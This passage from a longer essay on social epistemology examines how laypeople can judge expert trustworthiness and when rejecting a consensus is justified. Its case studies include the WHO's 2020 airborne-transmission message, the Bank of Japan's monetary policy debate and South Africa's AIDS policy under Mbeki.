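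Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, although checking one seems to require knowing the right answers. His solution is that laypeople can later check some claims that only experts could assess at first. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with a car can tell whether it starts after a mechanic repairs it. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can train or vouch for others, so a layperson does not have to test every expert separately.

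Often, though, there is no track record to check. Jurors, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Whether it is easy to identify trustworthy scientists

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can find out which scientists to trust about global warming. She ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field itself. In her ranking, the weight of a person's testimony rises most steeply once they regularly publish research in the field. She also recommends checking whether people show signs of dishonesty, such as quoting opponents out of context, or fail to respond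 to criticism.

She illustrates the last of these with an imaginary exchange about evolution. A denier says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist responds with a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

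To show how little effort checking takes, Anderson searched Google for "global warming" and started from the Wikipedia article near the top of the results. It led her to a survey of scientific papers, of which 75 per cent accepted human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. Anderson therefore thinks that Americans who doubt the consensus can identify trustworthy scientists but are not disposed to. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values.

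Elijah Millgram takes nearly the opposite view in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015). According to Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Millgram thinks fields have become so specialized that each has its own standards for a good argument, and that even a well-educated expert in one field cannot tell real experts from fake ones in another. A university dean, for instance, cannot judge candidates for a job in an unfamiliar subject and has to rely on the department.

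In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen accepts much of this but thinks laypeople can often judge a field by its results. Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if an average adult can recognize its successes, and *subtle* if only experts can. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. A subtle field with no such link to an obvious one is a *cognitive island*. Nguyen suspects that morality and art criticism are islands. People with poor judgment on these subjects will tend to choose bad advisers, who will make their judgment worse.

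Nguyen's tests have an advantage over most of Anderson's, which, as Worsnip points out, measure status. A high rank among climate scientists will not persuade someone who thinks that universities and journals favour people who believe in climate change, but planes stay in the air whatever anyone thinks of universities. Tests like Nguyen's only support trust in a field as a whole, so a passenger cannot use them to judge whether a particular engineer is right about a new alloy.

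### Levy's case against the criteria

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's criteria are sensible and that people already use them. But he argues that they cannot help someone who has no idea whom to trust, or who trusts the wrong people. When a dispute persists, applying any of them requires answering a further question that only a specialist could settle:

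- *Arguments*: paid advocates prepare well, and may outshine real experts who are not used to debating.
- *Agreement*: dissenters reply that the majority is guilty of groupthink. Scientists have to rely on one another, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much.
- *Credentials*: both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, who became an ally of the campaign against climate science, had been president of the United States National Academy of Sciences.
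- *Interests*: climate sceptics say that climate scientists need to win grants.
- *Track records*: sceptics claim that somebody has manipulated the temperature data. Even with a mechanic, drivers can tell whether their new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgment on questions outside their field. Levy thinks laypeople who try to settle a dispute between experts are doing much the same thing and are at least as likely to go wrong.

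Levy thinks the criteria allow people to *extend* trust they already have, but not to *ground* it. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor at one of them, while someone who trusts a rival set of institutions will reason the same way and arrive at different experts. Levy admits that "trust well" is not very useful advice, but he thinks it is correct. He would rather improve people's surroundings, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach. He compares this to the trade associations that developed when buyers and sellers no longer knew each other personally.

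This argument is convincing for long-running public disputes, especially when one side has money to spend on looking respectable. It is less convincing as a general claim, because a passenger who has seen thousands of planes land safely trusts planes because of those landings, not because they trust some other institution. Levy partly anticipates this objection when he says that disputes tend not to last where track records are easy to read. But if so, the criteria may look useless mainly because the questions they can settle are no longer in dispute.

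### The doomsday cult

Levy had defended a related view in his book *Bad Beliefs*, that many people who reject established science are responding rationally to testimony from people they trust. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, share his preference for improving the information around people over teaching them critical thinking. But they object that his view makes it rational to defer uncritically to whoever counts as an authority in one's own group. On their reading, a creationist who believes a preacher about the age of the Earth is rational, and would be irrational to try to assess the preacher's expertise.

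Simpson and Handfield imagine a member of a doomsday cult whose clever and charismatic leader has predicted that the world will end on a certain date. The date passes, and the leader explains why the end will come twelve months later. The follower, now slightly worried, asks another apparently credible person, who says the group is a cult. Both advisers seem to be authorities, so the follower can't choose between them just by deferring to authorities. The follower may be unable to find a mistake in the leader's astronomy, but Simpson and Handfield think the follower should clearly stop trusting someone who makes excuses like this.

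They also argue that Levy's own programme needs people who don't defer uncritically, because somebody has to decide which news sources are reliable before anyone can give them a wider reach.

Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that his critics have misread him, though he accepts some of the blame. He says he never meant that deference should be uncritical. He thinks people automatically consider whether a speaker is competent, has a motive to mislead and is saying something plausible, so they don't need to be taught to do it. In his view, people usually acquire false beliefs because they already had false beliefs about who is reliable.

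Levy agrees that the follower should be critical, but he rejects any general rule of distrusting experts who seem to be making excuses. Climate sceptics, for example, say that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" to explain away cold weather. A layperson who thinks they have caught experts making excuses is usually mistaken. Levy thinks laypeople should be very slow to reach that conclusion, and should never do so without help from people with the relevant expertise. He wants experts to dissent, but only within the narrow area they know well.

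Levy is right that laypeople are bad at recognizing excuses, but the follower doesn't need to recognize one. The leader said the world would end on a particular date, and it didn't. Anyone can check a failed prediction like this, which is the kind Goldman had in mind. A cold winter is different because it doesn't contradict a forecast that the average global temperature will rise over decades. Laypeople can fairly hold a failed prediction against an expert if it was specific and they know exactly what the expert said.

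### Experts who admit what they do not know

Goldman did not claim that his list was complete. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, proposes adding a willingness to admit ignorance. If Tp means that an adviser asserts a claim, p, and Hq means that the same adviser admits not knowing whether some other claim, q, is true, then usually:

P(p | Tp and Hq) > P(p | Tp)

A claim is more likely to be true if the person who asserts it has also said "I don't know" about something else, mainly because people who admit ignorance on one question are probably less inclined to make things up on others. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether cannabis relieves depression, and one of them has previously admitted not knowing whether music helps people with epilepsy. Other things being equal, Skipper would trust that doctor slightly more.

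An invented example shows how much more we could trust an adviser who has admitted ignorance on a hard question. Half of all advisers are careful and half are bluffers. Both groups give equally many confident answers, but careful advisers' confident answers are right 95 per cent of the time and bluffers' 60 per cent, so a confident answer from an unknown adviser has a 77.5 per cent chance of being right. When asked a hard question, careful advisers admit ignorance half the time and bluffers a tenth of the time. An adviser who admits ignorance therefore has an 83 per cent chance of being careful (0.25/0.30), and that adviser's confident answer to another question has about an 89 per cent chance of being right.

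Skipper claims only that there is usually some effect, not that it is large. The rule also has exceptions. If a friend names the capital of France but claims not to know the capital of Italy, the admission is odd and gives no reason to trust the friend more. The rule doesn't apply to someone who expresses doubt about p itself, either. And modesty is easy to fake once people know that it inspires trust. For example, a salesman can admit to knowing nothing about opera so that customers trust what he says about his product.

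### Finding out what the experts agree on

Someone can know perfectly well who the experts are and still be wrong about what they think. Most people could name the profession that studies viruses, but few have ever asked a virologist anything. They learn what specialists believe from other sources, which can misstate it in different ways. For settled questions, a reasonable ranking from most to least dependable is:

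1. *Textbooks and reference works.* Their authors want to teach what the field accepts, and specialists who use them can complain about errors. Their main faults are that they fall behind and copy one another. Many school textbooks went on printing a map of the tongue, with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back, long after researchers had found that all parts of the tongue's edge can detect every basic taste.
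2. *Surveys of specialists.* These measure opinion directly and are better than textbooks at revealing disagreement. But the wording of the statement and the choice of people to ask can change the result, as the survey about COVID-19 showed, and nobody has surveyed specialists on most questions.
3. *Institutional statements.* A small committee usually writes these, and it may leave out disagreements to produce a text that every member can sign. The statement may also mix findings with advice, so that a sensible precaution looks like an established fact.
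4. *Press reports.* Journalists prefer new and surprising findings, which are the least settled. They may also quote one person from each side, which makes a tiny minority look like half the field. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined a sample of articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers, and found that 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes.

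Textbooks may not cover a recent question, in which case a good review of the research is more useful. Anderson recommends such reviews, along with surveys and reports from leading scientific bodies. But reviews of published papers can understate agreement, because specialists seldom write down what they all take for granted.

### The message that COVID-19 was not airborne

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a Twitter post with "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and advised people to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

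The message relied on a distinction between droplets, which fall within about a metre, and particles smaller than about five micrometres, which can float. In a more cautious scientific brief published the same week, the WHO noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission, but said the virus might become airborne during some medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube.

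Many scientists who study aerosols, or particles suspended in air, disagreed. They knew that particles much larger than five micrometres can float, and that people give them off just by breathing and talking. On 1 April, a committee of the United States National Academies told the White House that the available studies were consistent with people releasing the virus in normal breathing. That month, 36 specialists led by the physicist Lidia Morawska urged the WHO to take airborne transmission seriously, but had little success.

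In July, Morawska and Donald Milton, who studies how respiratory viruses spread, published an open letter backed by 239 scientists from 32 countries. Within days the WHO said it could not rule out airborne transmission in crowded and badly ventilated indoor spaces. In April 2021 it stated on its website that the virus could spread through the air in such places, but it did not use the word "airborne" there until that December. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that the organization should have acknowledged this much earlier.

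The message never reported a consensus of the relevant specialists, so this was not a case of experts changing their minds about a settled question. Those specialists included aerosol scientists as well as virologists and doctors, but the WHO had relied mainly on experts in hospital infection control. Many of the infection-control experts probably did agree with the message as they understood it. Hospitals use "airborne" as a label for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, which require special ventilation and masks, while physicists use the word to describe how particles move. The case therefore failed Miller's condition that experts mean the same things by their terms.

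The evidence was also weak. Investigators had mostly found infections among people who had been close together, but floating particles would produce the same pattern, since they are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out.

The open letter was signed by 239 scientists with relevant expertise, enough to show that specialists had not agreed that the virus was *not* airborne. It did not establish a consensus that the virus was airborne, because the signatories were self-selected and a group of physicians published a reply disputing the letter.

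A layperson who saw only the message in March could not have known any of this, and had some reason to believe the message, since the WHO is usually a good source. But the virus had been known for only about three months, so hardly any claim about how it spread could have been a basic fact yet. Anyone who opened the brief would also have seen that it was less certain than the message. It would have been reasonable to keep a distance and wash one's hands, as the WHO advised, while treating the claim about airborne spread as provisional.

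### Basic facts and rival communities

For most basic facts, laypeople hardly need to solve the novice's problem. Choosing between two surgeons who recommend different operations requires knowing which is better, but any competent historian will date the Battle of Hastings to 1066, so a layperson who mistakes a mediocre medievalist for a great one will still get the right date. Many basic facts also belong to fields whose results laypeople can see. For example, people who have never met a chemist can see that solder melts when it should.

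It is also easier to find out what the experts agree on when the facts are basic. Authors mention such facts in passing in books about other subjects, and the usual sources all agree on them, so it matters less which one a layperson consults.

These advantages largely disappear when rival communities each claim to be the experts. Geologists have established that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. But some creationist organizations, which hold that it is only a few thousand years old, employ people with doctorates in science and publish their own journals and textbooks. A child who grows up among their supporters may look the question up, check the authors' degrees and find the same answer in every book in the house. Levy's argument applies fully here, because the child reaches the wrong answer despite using the right criteria.

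Nguyen's idea of linking one field to another helps a little. Geologists date rocks by the decay of radioactive elements, and nuclear engineers have to understand the same process to run a reactor. But creationists can answer that decay was faster in the past, and most laypeople would not know how to refute this.

The membership of each community is better evidence. The scientists who accept an old Earth include Christians, Muslims, Hindus and atheists, whereas nearly all those who defend a young one belong to religious groups that teach it, so one could have predicted their opinion from their religion alone. People can discover this without studying geology, though members of those groups may distrust whoever tells them. They are more likely to listen to someone they already trust, such as a geologist who goes to their church.

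## When a layperson has grounds to reject a consensus

Even a layperson who has found the right experts need not accept everything they agree on. Experts give advice as well as facts, and they sometimes speak about subjects they have not studied. Occasionally a whole field is wrong about its own subject and an outsider can tell.

### Value judgments inside expert advice

In early 2020, epidemiologists advised governments to keep people at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. The philosopher Iskra Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that they were experts on only part of the question. A lockdown also puts people out of work and harms the mental health of those who live alone, and epidemiologists do not specialize in these effects. Weighing these harms against the infections a lockdown prevents is outside epidemiology too. Fileva concludes that even if every epidemiologist had given this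 advice, it would not have counted as expert knowledge, or even as expert opinion.

Suppose the advice is that everyone should stay at home for a month. It combines several claims:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Whom to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A virus causes the disease | Basic fact | Virologists |
| People who meet less often infect each other less | Established causal claim | Epidemiologists |
| A month at home will halve the number of deaths | Forecast | Epidemiologists, but with much less confidence |
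| Some people will lose their jobs or become depressed | Forecast from other fields | Economists and psychiatrists |
| Preventing the deaths is worth the harm | Value judgment | No scientific field can settle this |

A layperson could accept all the factual claims and still oppose the lockdown, or doubt the forecasts and support it as a precaution. People often make the mistake of doubting that the virus is dangerous because they dislike the advice.

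Worsnip makes the same point about other fields. An economist may know which policies raise national income without being an authority on whether a country should pursue higher income or greater equality. Climate scientists have no special expertise on what people owe to future generations. Worsnip adds that experts who seem to preach about values risk making people resent and distrust them, presumably on factual questions too.

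Advice to individuals can also contain value judgments. In Fileva's example, chemotherapy would reduce the chance that Ana's cancer returns by 10 per cent, but she would lose her hair, feel sick and miss several months of work at an important time in her career. Sam is 75, retired and already bald, so the same treatment may suit him better. Every oncologist might recommend it to both of them. Ana should believe what they tell her about the risks and benefits, but she knows better than they do how much her career matters to her.

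Some value judgments are harmless. Physicists have to care more about evidence than about beauty when choosing between theories, and Fileva counts such values as part of their field. Others are so obvious that nobody needs an expert to make them. A doctor who recommends a painless, life-saving injection without side effects is assuming that a brief injection is better than death, and it would be silly to object.

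Separating facts from values can also make experts look less divided. Fileva mentions a study by Victor Fuchs, who found that economists broadly agreed on factual questions but split almost evenly on questions that involved values.

The separation is not always clean, however. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner's argument matters for new or uncertain claims, such as the early ones about whether COVID-19 was airborne, but it matters little for basic facts, where the evidence is strong enough to meet any reasonable standard.

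### Trespassing, forecasts and broad interpretations

Worsnip says that experts who claim authority about values are trespassing, a term he takes from Nathan Ballantyne. Experts can also trespass on other scientific fields. The chemist Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later recommended large doses of vitamin C for cancer. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic tested this in two randomized trials and found no benefit. Few cancer specialists agreed with Pauling, so patients who ignored his advice were not rejecting a consensus, and they had no reason to doubt what he said about chemical bonds.

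Experts are often much worse at forecasting than at establishing facts, even within their own field. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who made many thousands of predictions about politics and economics. They did barely better than well-informed people from other fields, and worse than simple statistical formulas. Meteorologists do much better at predicting tomorrow's weather, partly because they quickly find out when they are wrong. A layperson can doubt a political forecast without doubting the facts behind it, but has no reason to think their own forecast would be better.

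Broad interpretations also seem more credible when the basic facts in them are correct. A book that blames the fall of Rome on the army may get every date and battle right, but that is no reason to believe the army mattered more than taxes or disease.

### When experts are worse placed than outsiders

Someone who rejects a basic fact usually has to claim that the experts are wrong about their own subject, not that they have strayed into values or forecasts. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer allows this only when the layperson has good reason to believe either that something about the experts makes them less able than ordinary people to judge the evidence, or that most of them have never seriously tried. He also has in mind questions that are fairly easy to answer for anyone who approaches them properly.

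A layperson can't reject a consensus just because the experts might be biased, since ordinary people might be just as biased. Careless mistakes by experts aren't enough either, unless ordinary people make fewer. But intelligence does not reliably protect experts from bias. Huemer cites Hilary Kornblith's argument that clever people can use their intelligence to find reasons for false beliefs they like.

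The story about spinach and the decimal point fits the second situation. The writers who repeated it had not looked for the original error, so a criminologist could discover the problem by looking for that error himself. The count of 48 human chromosomes fits neither situation, because biologists had examined the chromosomes and laypeople could not have counted them better.

American psychiatrists were once worse placed than some outsiders to judge whether homosexuality was a mental disorder. The profession officially classified it as one until 1973. Fileva thinks this was never a purely medical judgment, and that psychiatrists' agreement did not make it one. Their evidence was also misleading, because many of the gay people they studied were patients.

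Frank Kameny, an astronomer who campaigned in the 1960s against classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, had no training in psychiatry. But he had private evidence, because he knew many gay people who were healthy, and he understood that a sample of patients is a poor guide to people who never seek treatment. He also had support in the relevant sciences. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of whom were in therapy. Specialists who did not know which men were gay could not distinguish the two groups by their results.

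Kameny was right to reject the psychiatric consensus that homosexuality was a disorder. But calling something a disorder is partly a value judgment, and few people who disagree with experts have evidence as good as his.

### "How are you better?"

People who reject a consensus often begin by listing the experts' faults. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis replies with the question "How are you better?" He describes four ways in which an attack on a field can succeed and still leave the experts more reliable than their critic:

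- *The fault removes only one of their advantages.* Economists may be poor at predicting recessions, but they still know more economics than a critic whose predictions are no better.
- *The critic has the same fault.* If political bias distorts professional economics, it probably distorts amateur economics as well.
- *The experts are still better overall.* Drug companies have bad incentives, but they also make money by finding drugs that work.
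- *Somebody else is better than both.* A critic who shows that academic philosophers are hopeless on consciousness should next ask what other thoughtful people believe about it.

Lewis is particularly suspicious of attacks so sweeping that they leave the critic with no equals. He compares such critics to Moses coming down from Mount Sinai with the word of God.

An invented example shows how much a bias must reduce experts' reliability before a layperson should reject their answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, and a layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time disagrees with the experts. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If a bias has reduced the experts' reliability from 98 to 75 per cent, the layperson should still be 67 per cent confident that the experts are right (0.30/0.45). If the bias has made the experts no better than a coin toss,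 the layperson should ignore them, but should then be only 60 per cent confident of their own answer. Even completely discrediting the experts does not show that they are wrong, though many people who discover a scandal in a field become certain of the opposite view.

### Incentives and the Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of modesty goes too far. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that people can work out where experts are likely to fail by looking at the experts' incentives.

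He begins with share prices, which he thinks an amateur cannot predict better than the market. Anyone who finds an underpriced share can make money by buying it, which raises its price. Thousands of well-paid professionals are looking for such mistakes, so few obvious ones last.

A central bank is different. Only the Bank of Japan controls the supply of yen, and its governors do not earn a bonus when the economy grows. Investors may know that its policy is bad, but they cannot correct it, and they cannot profit from what they know if share prices already reflect the damage. Yudkowsky concludes that it would not be very surprising if the Bank kept making a serious mistake for years.

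Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that this had cost Japan trillions of dollars. He was not an economist and had relied on economics bloggers, including Scott Sumner, whose earlier predictions had impressed him. A friend asked how he could claim to know better than the Bank. Less than a month later, in 2013, a new governor started creating money on an enormous scale. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation), which had been falling, then grew by 2.3 per cent.

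In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander explains why central bankers might stick to a bad policy. They care about their reputations, and other central bankers consider it respectable to create little money and reckless to create a lot. Alexander gives made-up scores to the possible results:

| | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Banker creates little money | +10 | 0 |
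| Banker creates a lot of money | +10 | −10 |

If the chance of a collapse is *p* with little money and *q* with a lot, the banker's average scores are 10 − 10*p* and 10 − 20*q*. A banker who cares only about reputation will therefore create more money only if *q* is less than half of *p*. Suppose creating more money would reduce the chance of a collapse from 40 to 25 per cent. The banker would still decide against it, because the average score would fall from 6 to 5.

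This explains how a mistake could last, but it is not evidence that the Bank made one, because its governors would have had the same incentives if creating little money had been the right policy.

The evidence from Japan is also weaker than Yudkowsky thought. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) found from official figures that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession a few years earlier. It grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, but Barnett could not see a clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed mostly below the Bank's 2 per cent target until 2022. He argues only that the results are poor evidence that Yudkowsky knew better, not that the Bank was wrong to create more money. Sumner thinks "trillions of dollars" is too high, but still believes the policy raised real GDP, and notes that unemployment fell to very low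 levels.

Later estimates suggest a moderate benefit. According to The Japan Times (2024), a study by Bank of Japan economists found that the stimulus had raised GDP by up to 1.8 per cent on average and inflation by up to 0.7 percentage points. Japan's economy produces very roughly five trillion dollars a year, so even the highest estimate is about 90 billion dollars a year, or one trillion over the policy's eleven years. The Bank was judging its own work, and its past studies have generally been favourable. Its governor, Ueda (2024), was more guarded in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, saying that such measures had helped "to some extent" and that their effects were uncertain.

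A more basic problem with using this example against deference is that the Bank's policy was one committee's decision, not a consensus of economists. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that he cherry-picked the example, and that Nobel laureates, the economist Ben Bernanke and Japanese governments had all criticized the policy or pressed for a change. He had therefore sided with some experts against others. His side had not won over the profession, either. Sumner wrote on Econlib (2017) that he certainly hadn't convinced economists as a whole, and described himself as a tiny part of the "wisdom of crowds".

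The book's other main example is medical. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the usual lamp had not helped her. He could not find any studies of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 to hang 130 LED bulbs in their home. She got much better, though he said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people. Sandkühler and colleagues later tested a similar idea on 62 patients (*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, 2022). Patients with very bright rooms improved about as much as patients with standard lamps. This result does not rule out a benefit for people who have tried the standard lamp without success.

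Yudkowsky could try this without rejecting anything doctors believed. He only had to think they might not have tested it, and the experiment was cheap and fairly safe. Trying something experts have overlooked is much easier to justify than disbelieving something they have established.

In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), Yudkowsky warns that careless users of his method will find a broken system wherever they look, and will dismiss physicists' views on the Higgs boson because academia has bad incentives. Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex review, was still disappointed by the book's attack on modesty. He says the purpose of modesty is to avoid stupid mistakes, not to achieve great things. His father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, and was saved by remembering that nearly everyone who buys one regrets it. Alexander also compares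 the book to financial advice that is addressed only to Warren Buffett and tells the reader he is a brilliant investor. The advice may be right for Buffett, but many other people will think it is meant for them.

### Weak and strong modesty

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Yudkowsky, but he separates two views that people call modesty. He accepts the weak view, that other people's opinions and arguments are evidence. The strong view, which he rejects, is that nobody may trust their own judgment over other people's, or disagree much with the experts, without specific information that the experts lack. He complains that defenders of the strong view retreat to the weak one when challenged.

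Mowshowitz thinks expert opinion can stop being evidence for someone who has thought hard enough about a claim and about why the experts believe it. The experts may, for example, be repeating each other or saying what is socially acceptable. He accepts that people usually cannot give a question that much attention, and that modesty is useful when they can't.

His distinction is helpful because the strong view goes too far. It would have required an amateur who could do the algebra to ignore a mistake in a textbook. The weak view is enough to support deference about basic facts. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, giving the layperson's own judgment its proper weight barely lowered their confidence in the consensus. Thinking hard about the question helps only if it makes the layperson much more reliable, which usually requires learning the subject.

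### The burden of proof

The economist Bryan Caplan takes a position between these two views in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). In a passage that Hallquist quotes in *Trusting Expert Consensus*, Caplan says that experts can be wrong but deserve "the benefit of the doubt", so anyone who questions their consensus has the burden of proof. He accepts most of what economists agree on but rejects their usual assumption that voters are rational. He wrote the book because he considered it his responsibility to refute that assumption.

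Probability theory gives a rough measure of how strong the evidence against a consensus must be. Someone who is 98 per cent confident in a consensus thinks it is 49 times as likely to be right as wrong. To bring their confidence down to 50 per cent, new evidence would have to be 49 times as likely to turn up if the consensus were wrong as if it were right. When a layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time disagrees, that ratio is only 1.5 (0.6/0.4). If the consensus is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the ratio has to be 999. A feeling that historians have the date of a battle wrong cannot be evidence that strong, though a newly discovered chronicle might conceivably be.

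Caplan, an economist, was challenging his own profession. For everyone else, Levy's advice to enlist someone with the relevant expertise first is sound, but people can evade it by looking for an expert who already agrees with them. Fileva describes a woman who kept consulting doctors until she found one whose conclusion she liked. Fileva thinks this may be less bad than it sounds when doctors are divided and their opinions deserve about equal weight, since the woman at least avoids treatments that no doctor would recommend. Worsnip calls choosing experts this way motivated reasoning. It is plainly a mistake when nearly all experts agree, because a determined person can find a qualified dissenter on almost anything. It is safer to choose the expert first, without knowing their opinion, and to ask what most of their colleagues would say.

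### AIDS policy in South Africa

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in 1999. Specialists had long agreed that HIV causes AIDS, and combinations of antiretroviral drugs had sharply reduced deaths in rich countries. Mbeki had studied economics, not medicine. He read the work of scientists who denied the link, and came to doubt that HIV causes AIDS and that the drugs were safe.

In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, set up an advisory panel on AIDS and filled about half of it with people who disputed that HIV causes the disease. One of them was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, who claimed that HIV was harmless. That July more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous".

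The South African government delayed treatment anyway. The manufacturer of nevirapine, a drug that greatly reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her baby, had offered it for free, but the health ministry limited it to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered wider access in 2002. The government did not begin treating patients through a national programme until 2004.

Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated the cost in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008). They compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number whom the government could realistically have reached. They assumed that it could have increased treatment from 5 per cent of those who needed it in 2000 to 50 per cent in 2005. The actual figure in 2005 was 23 per cent. Multiplying the number of people who missed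 treatment by the average years of life that the drugs add, and doing a similar calculation for babies, they found that the delay had cost:

- more than 330,000 lives, or about 2.2 million years of life, because patients did not receive treatment
- about 1.6 million years of life because 35,000 babies were born with HIV.

These figures depend heavily on what the government could have achieved. The assumption of 50 per cent seems cautious, since neighbouring Botswana and Namibia were treating well over half of the people who needed the drugs by 2005. In *AIDS and the Scientific Governance of Medicine in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (2008), the economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the country with its Western Cape province, which had defied national policy and provided the drugs sooner. She estimated that doing the same nationwide would have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999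 and 2007. Both estimates put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands, though their closeness is partly a coincidence because they cover different years.

Mbeki had some reasons for distrust. The apartheid government had run a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, and drug companies were suing his government over a law intended to make medicines cheaper. But these were reasons to distrust particular officials and companies, and he still had no good answer to Lewis's question. They did not explain why researchers in universities and public laboratories around the world had reached the same conclusion, or make Mbeki better than those researchers at judging the evidence.

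He consulted experts, as Levy recommends, but chose them in a way that made a settled question look evenly divided. He also did not need to be certain of the consensus to act on it. Even someone only half convinced that HIV causes AIDS would have had a strong reason to give pregnant women a free drug that might save their children, unless they had good evidence that a dose or two was very dangerous.

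### Four claims compared

The same tests give different results for different kinds of claims:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What could justify rejecting it | Reasonable attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 | Basic fact | New documents that persuade historians | Believe it |
| Simvastatin lowers cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to make it | Basic fact | New experiments that persuade pharmacologists | Believe it |
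| Japan's economy will grow by 1.1 per cent next year | Forecast | Important news since the forecast | Treat it as a rough guide |
| The government should double the tax on cigarettes | Facts, forecasts and value judgments | Different values, or doubts about the forecasts | Defer on the facts only |

A layperson who doubted the date of the battle could not answer Lewis's question, and neither of Huemer's exceptions applies to the historians.

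Claims about how drugs work need more care, because some are better established than others. Biochemists can measure what simvastatin does to the enzyme. They have also established that common antidepressants such as fluoxetine make nerve cells reabsorb less serotonin, a chemical messenger. But this does not show that a lack of serotonin causes depression. Researchers have never established that it does, although advertisements and even some doctors used to present it as fact. A patient can reject that explanation and still accept what the drug does to nerve cells and the trials that test whether it helps.

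In January 2025, the Bank of Japan's Policy Board published a median growth forecast of 1.1 per cent for fiscal year 2025 (Tamura, 2025, *Economic Activity, Prices, and Monetary Policy in Japan*). By May, after the United States had announced new tariffs, the Board had cut the forecast to 0.5 per cent. Somebody who heard about the tariffs in April had good reason to think the January figure was too high, even if they knew less economics than the Board, because they had news that the Board did not have in January.

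The advice to raise cigarette taxes, like the advice about lockdowns, combines evidence with forecasts and value judgments. Doctors have established that smoking causes lung cancer, and economists have good evidence that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. How much less they would smoke after this tax increase is a forecast. In many countries poorer people are more likely to smoke, so they would pay a large share of the tax, though they might also gain the most from quitting. Voters can judge as well as doctors and economists whether that is fair and how far a government should go to discourage a dangerous habit.
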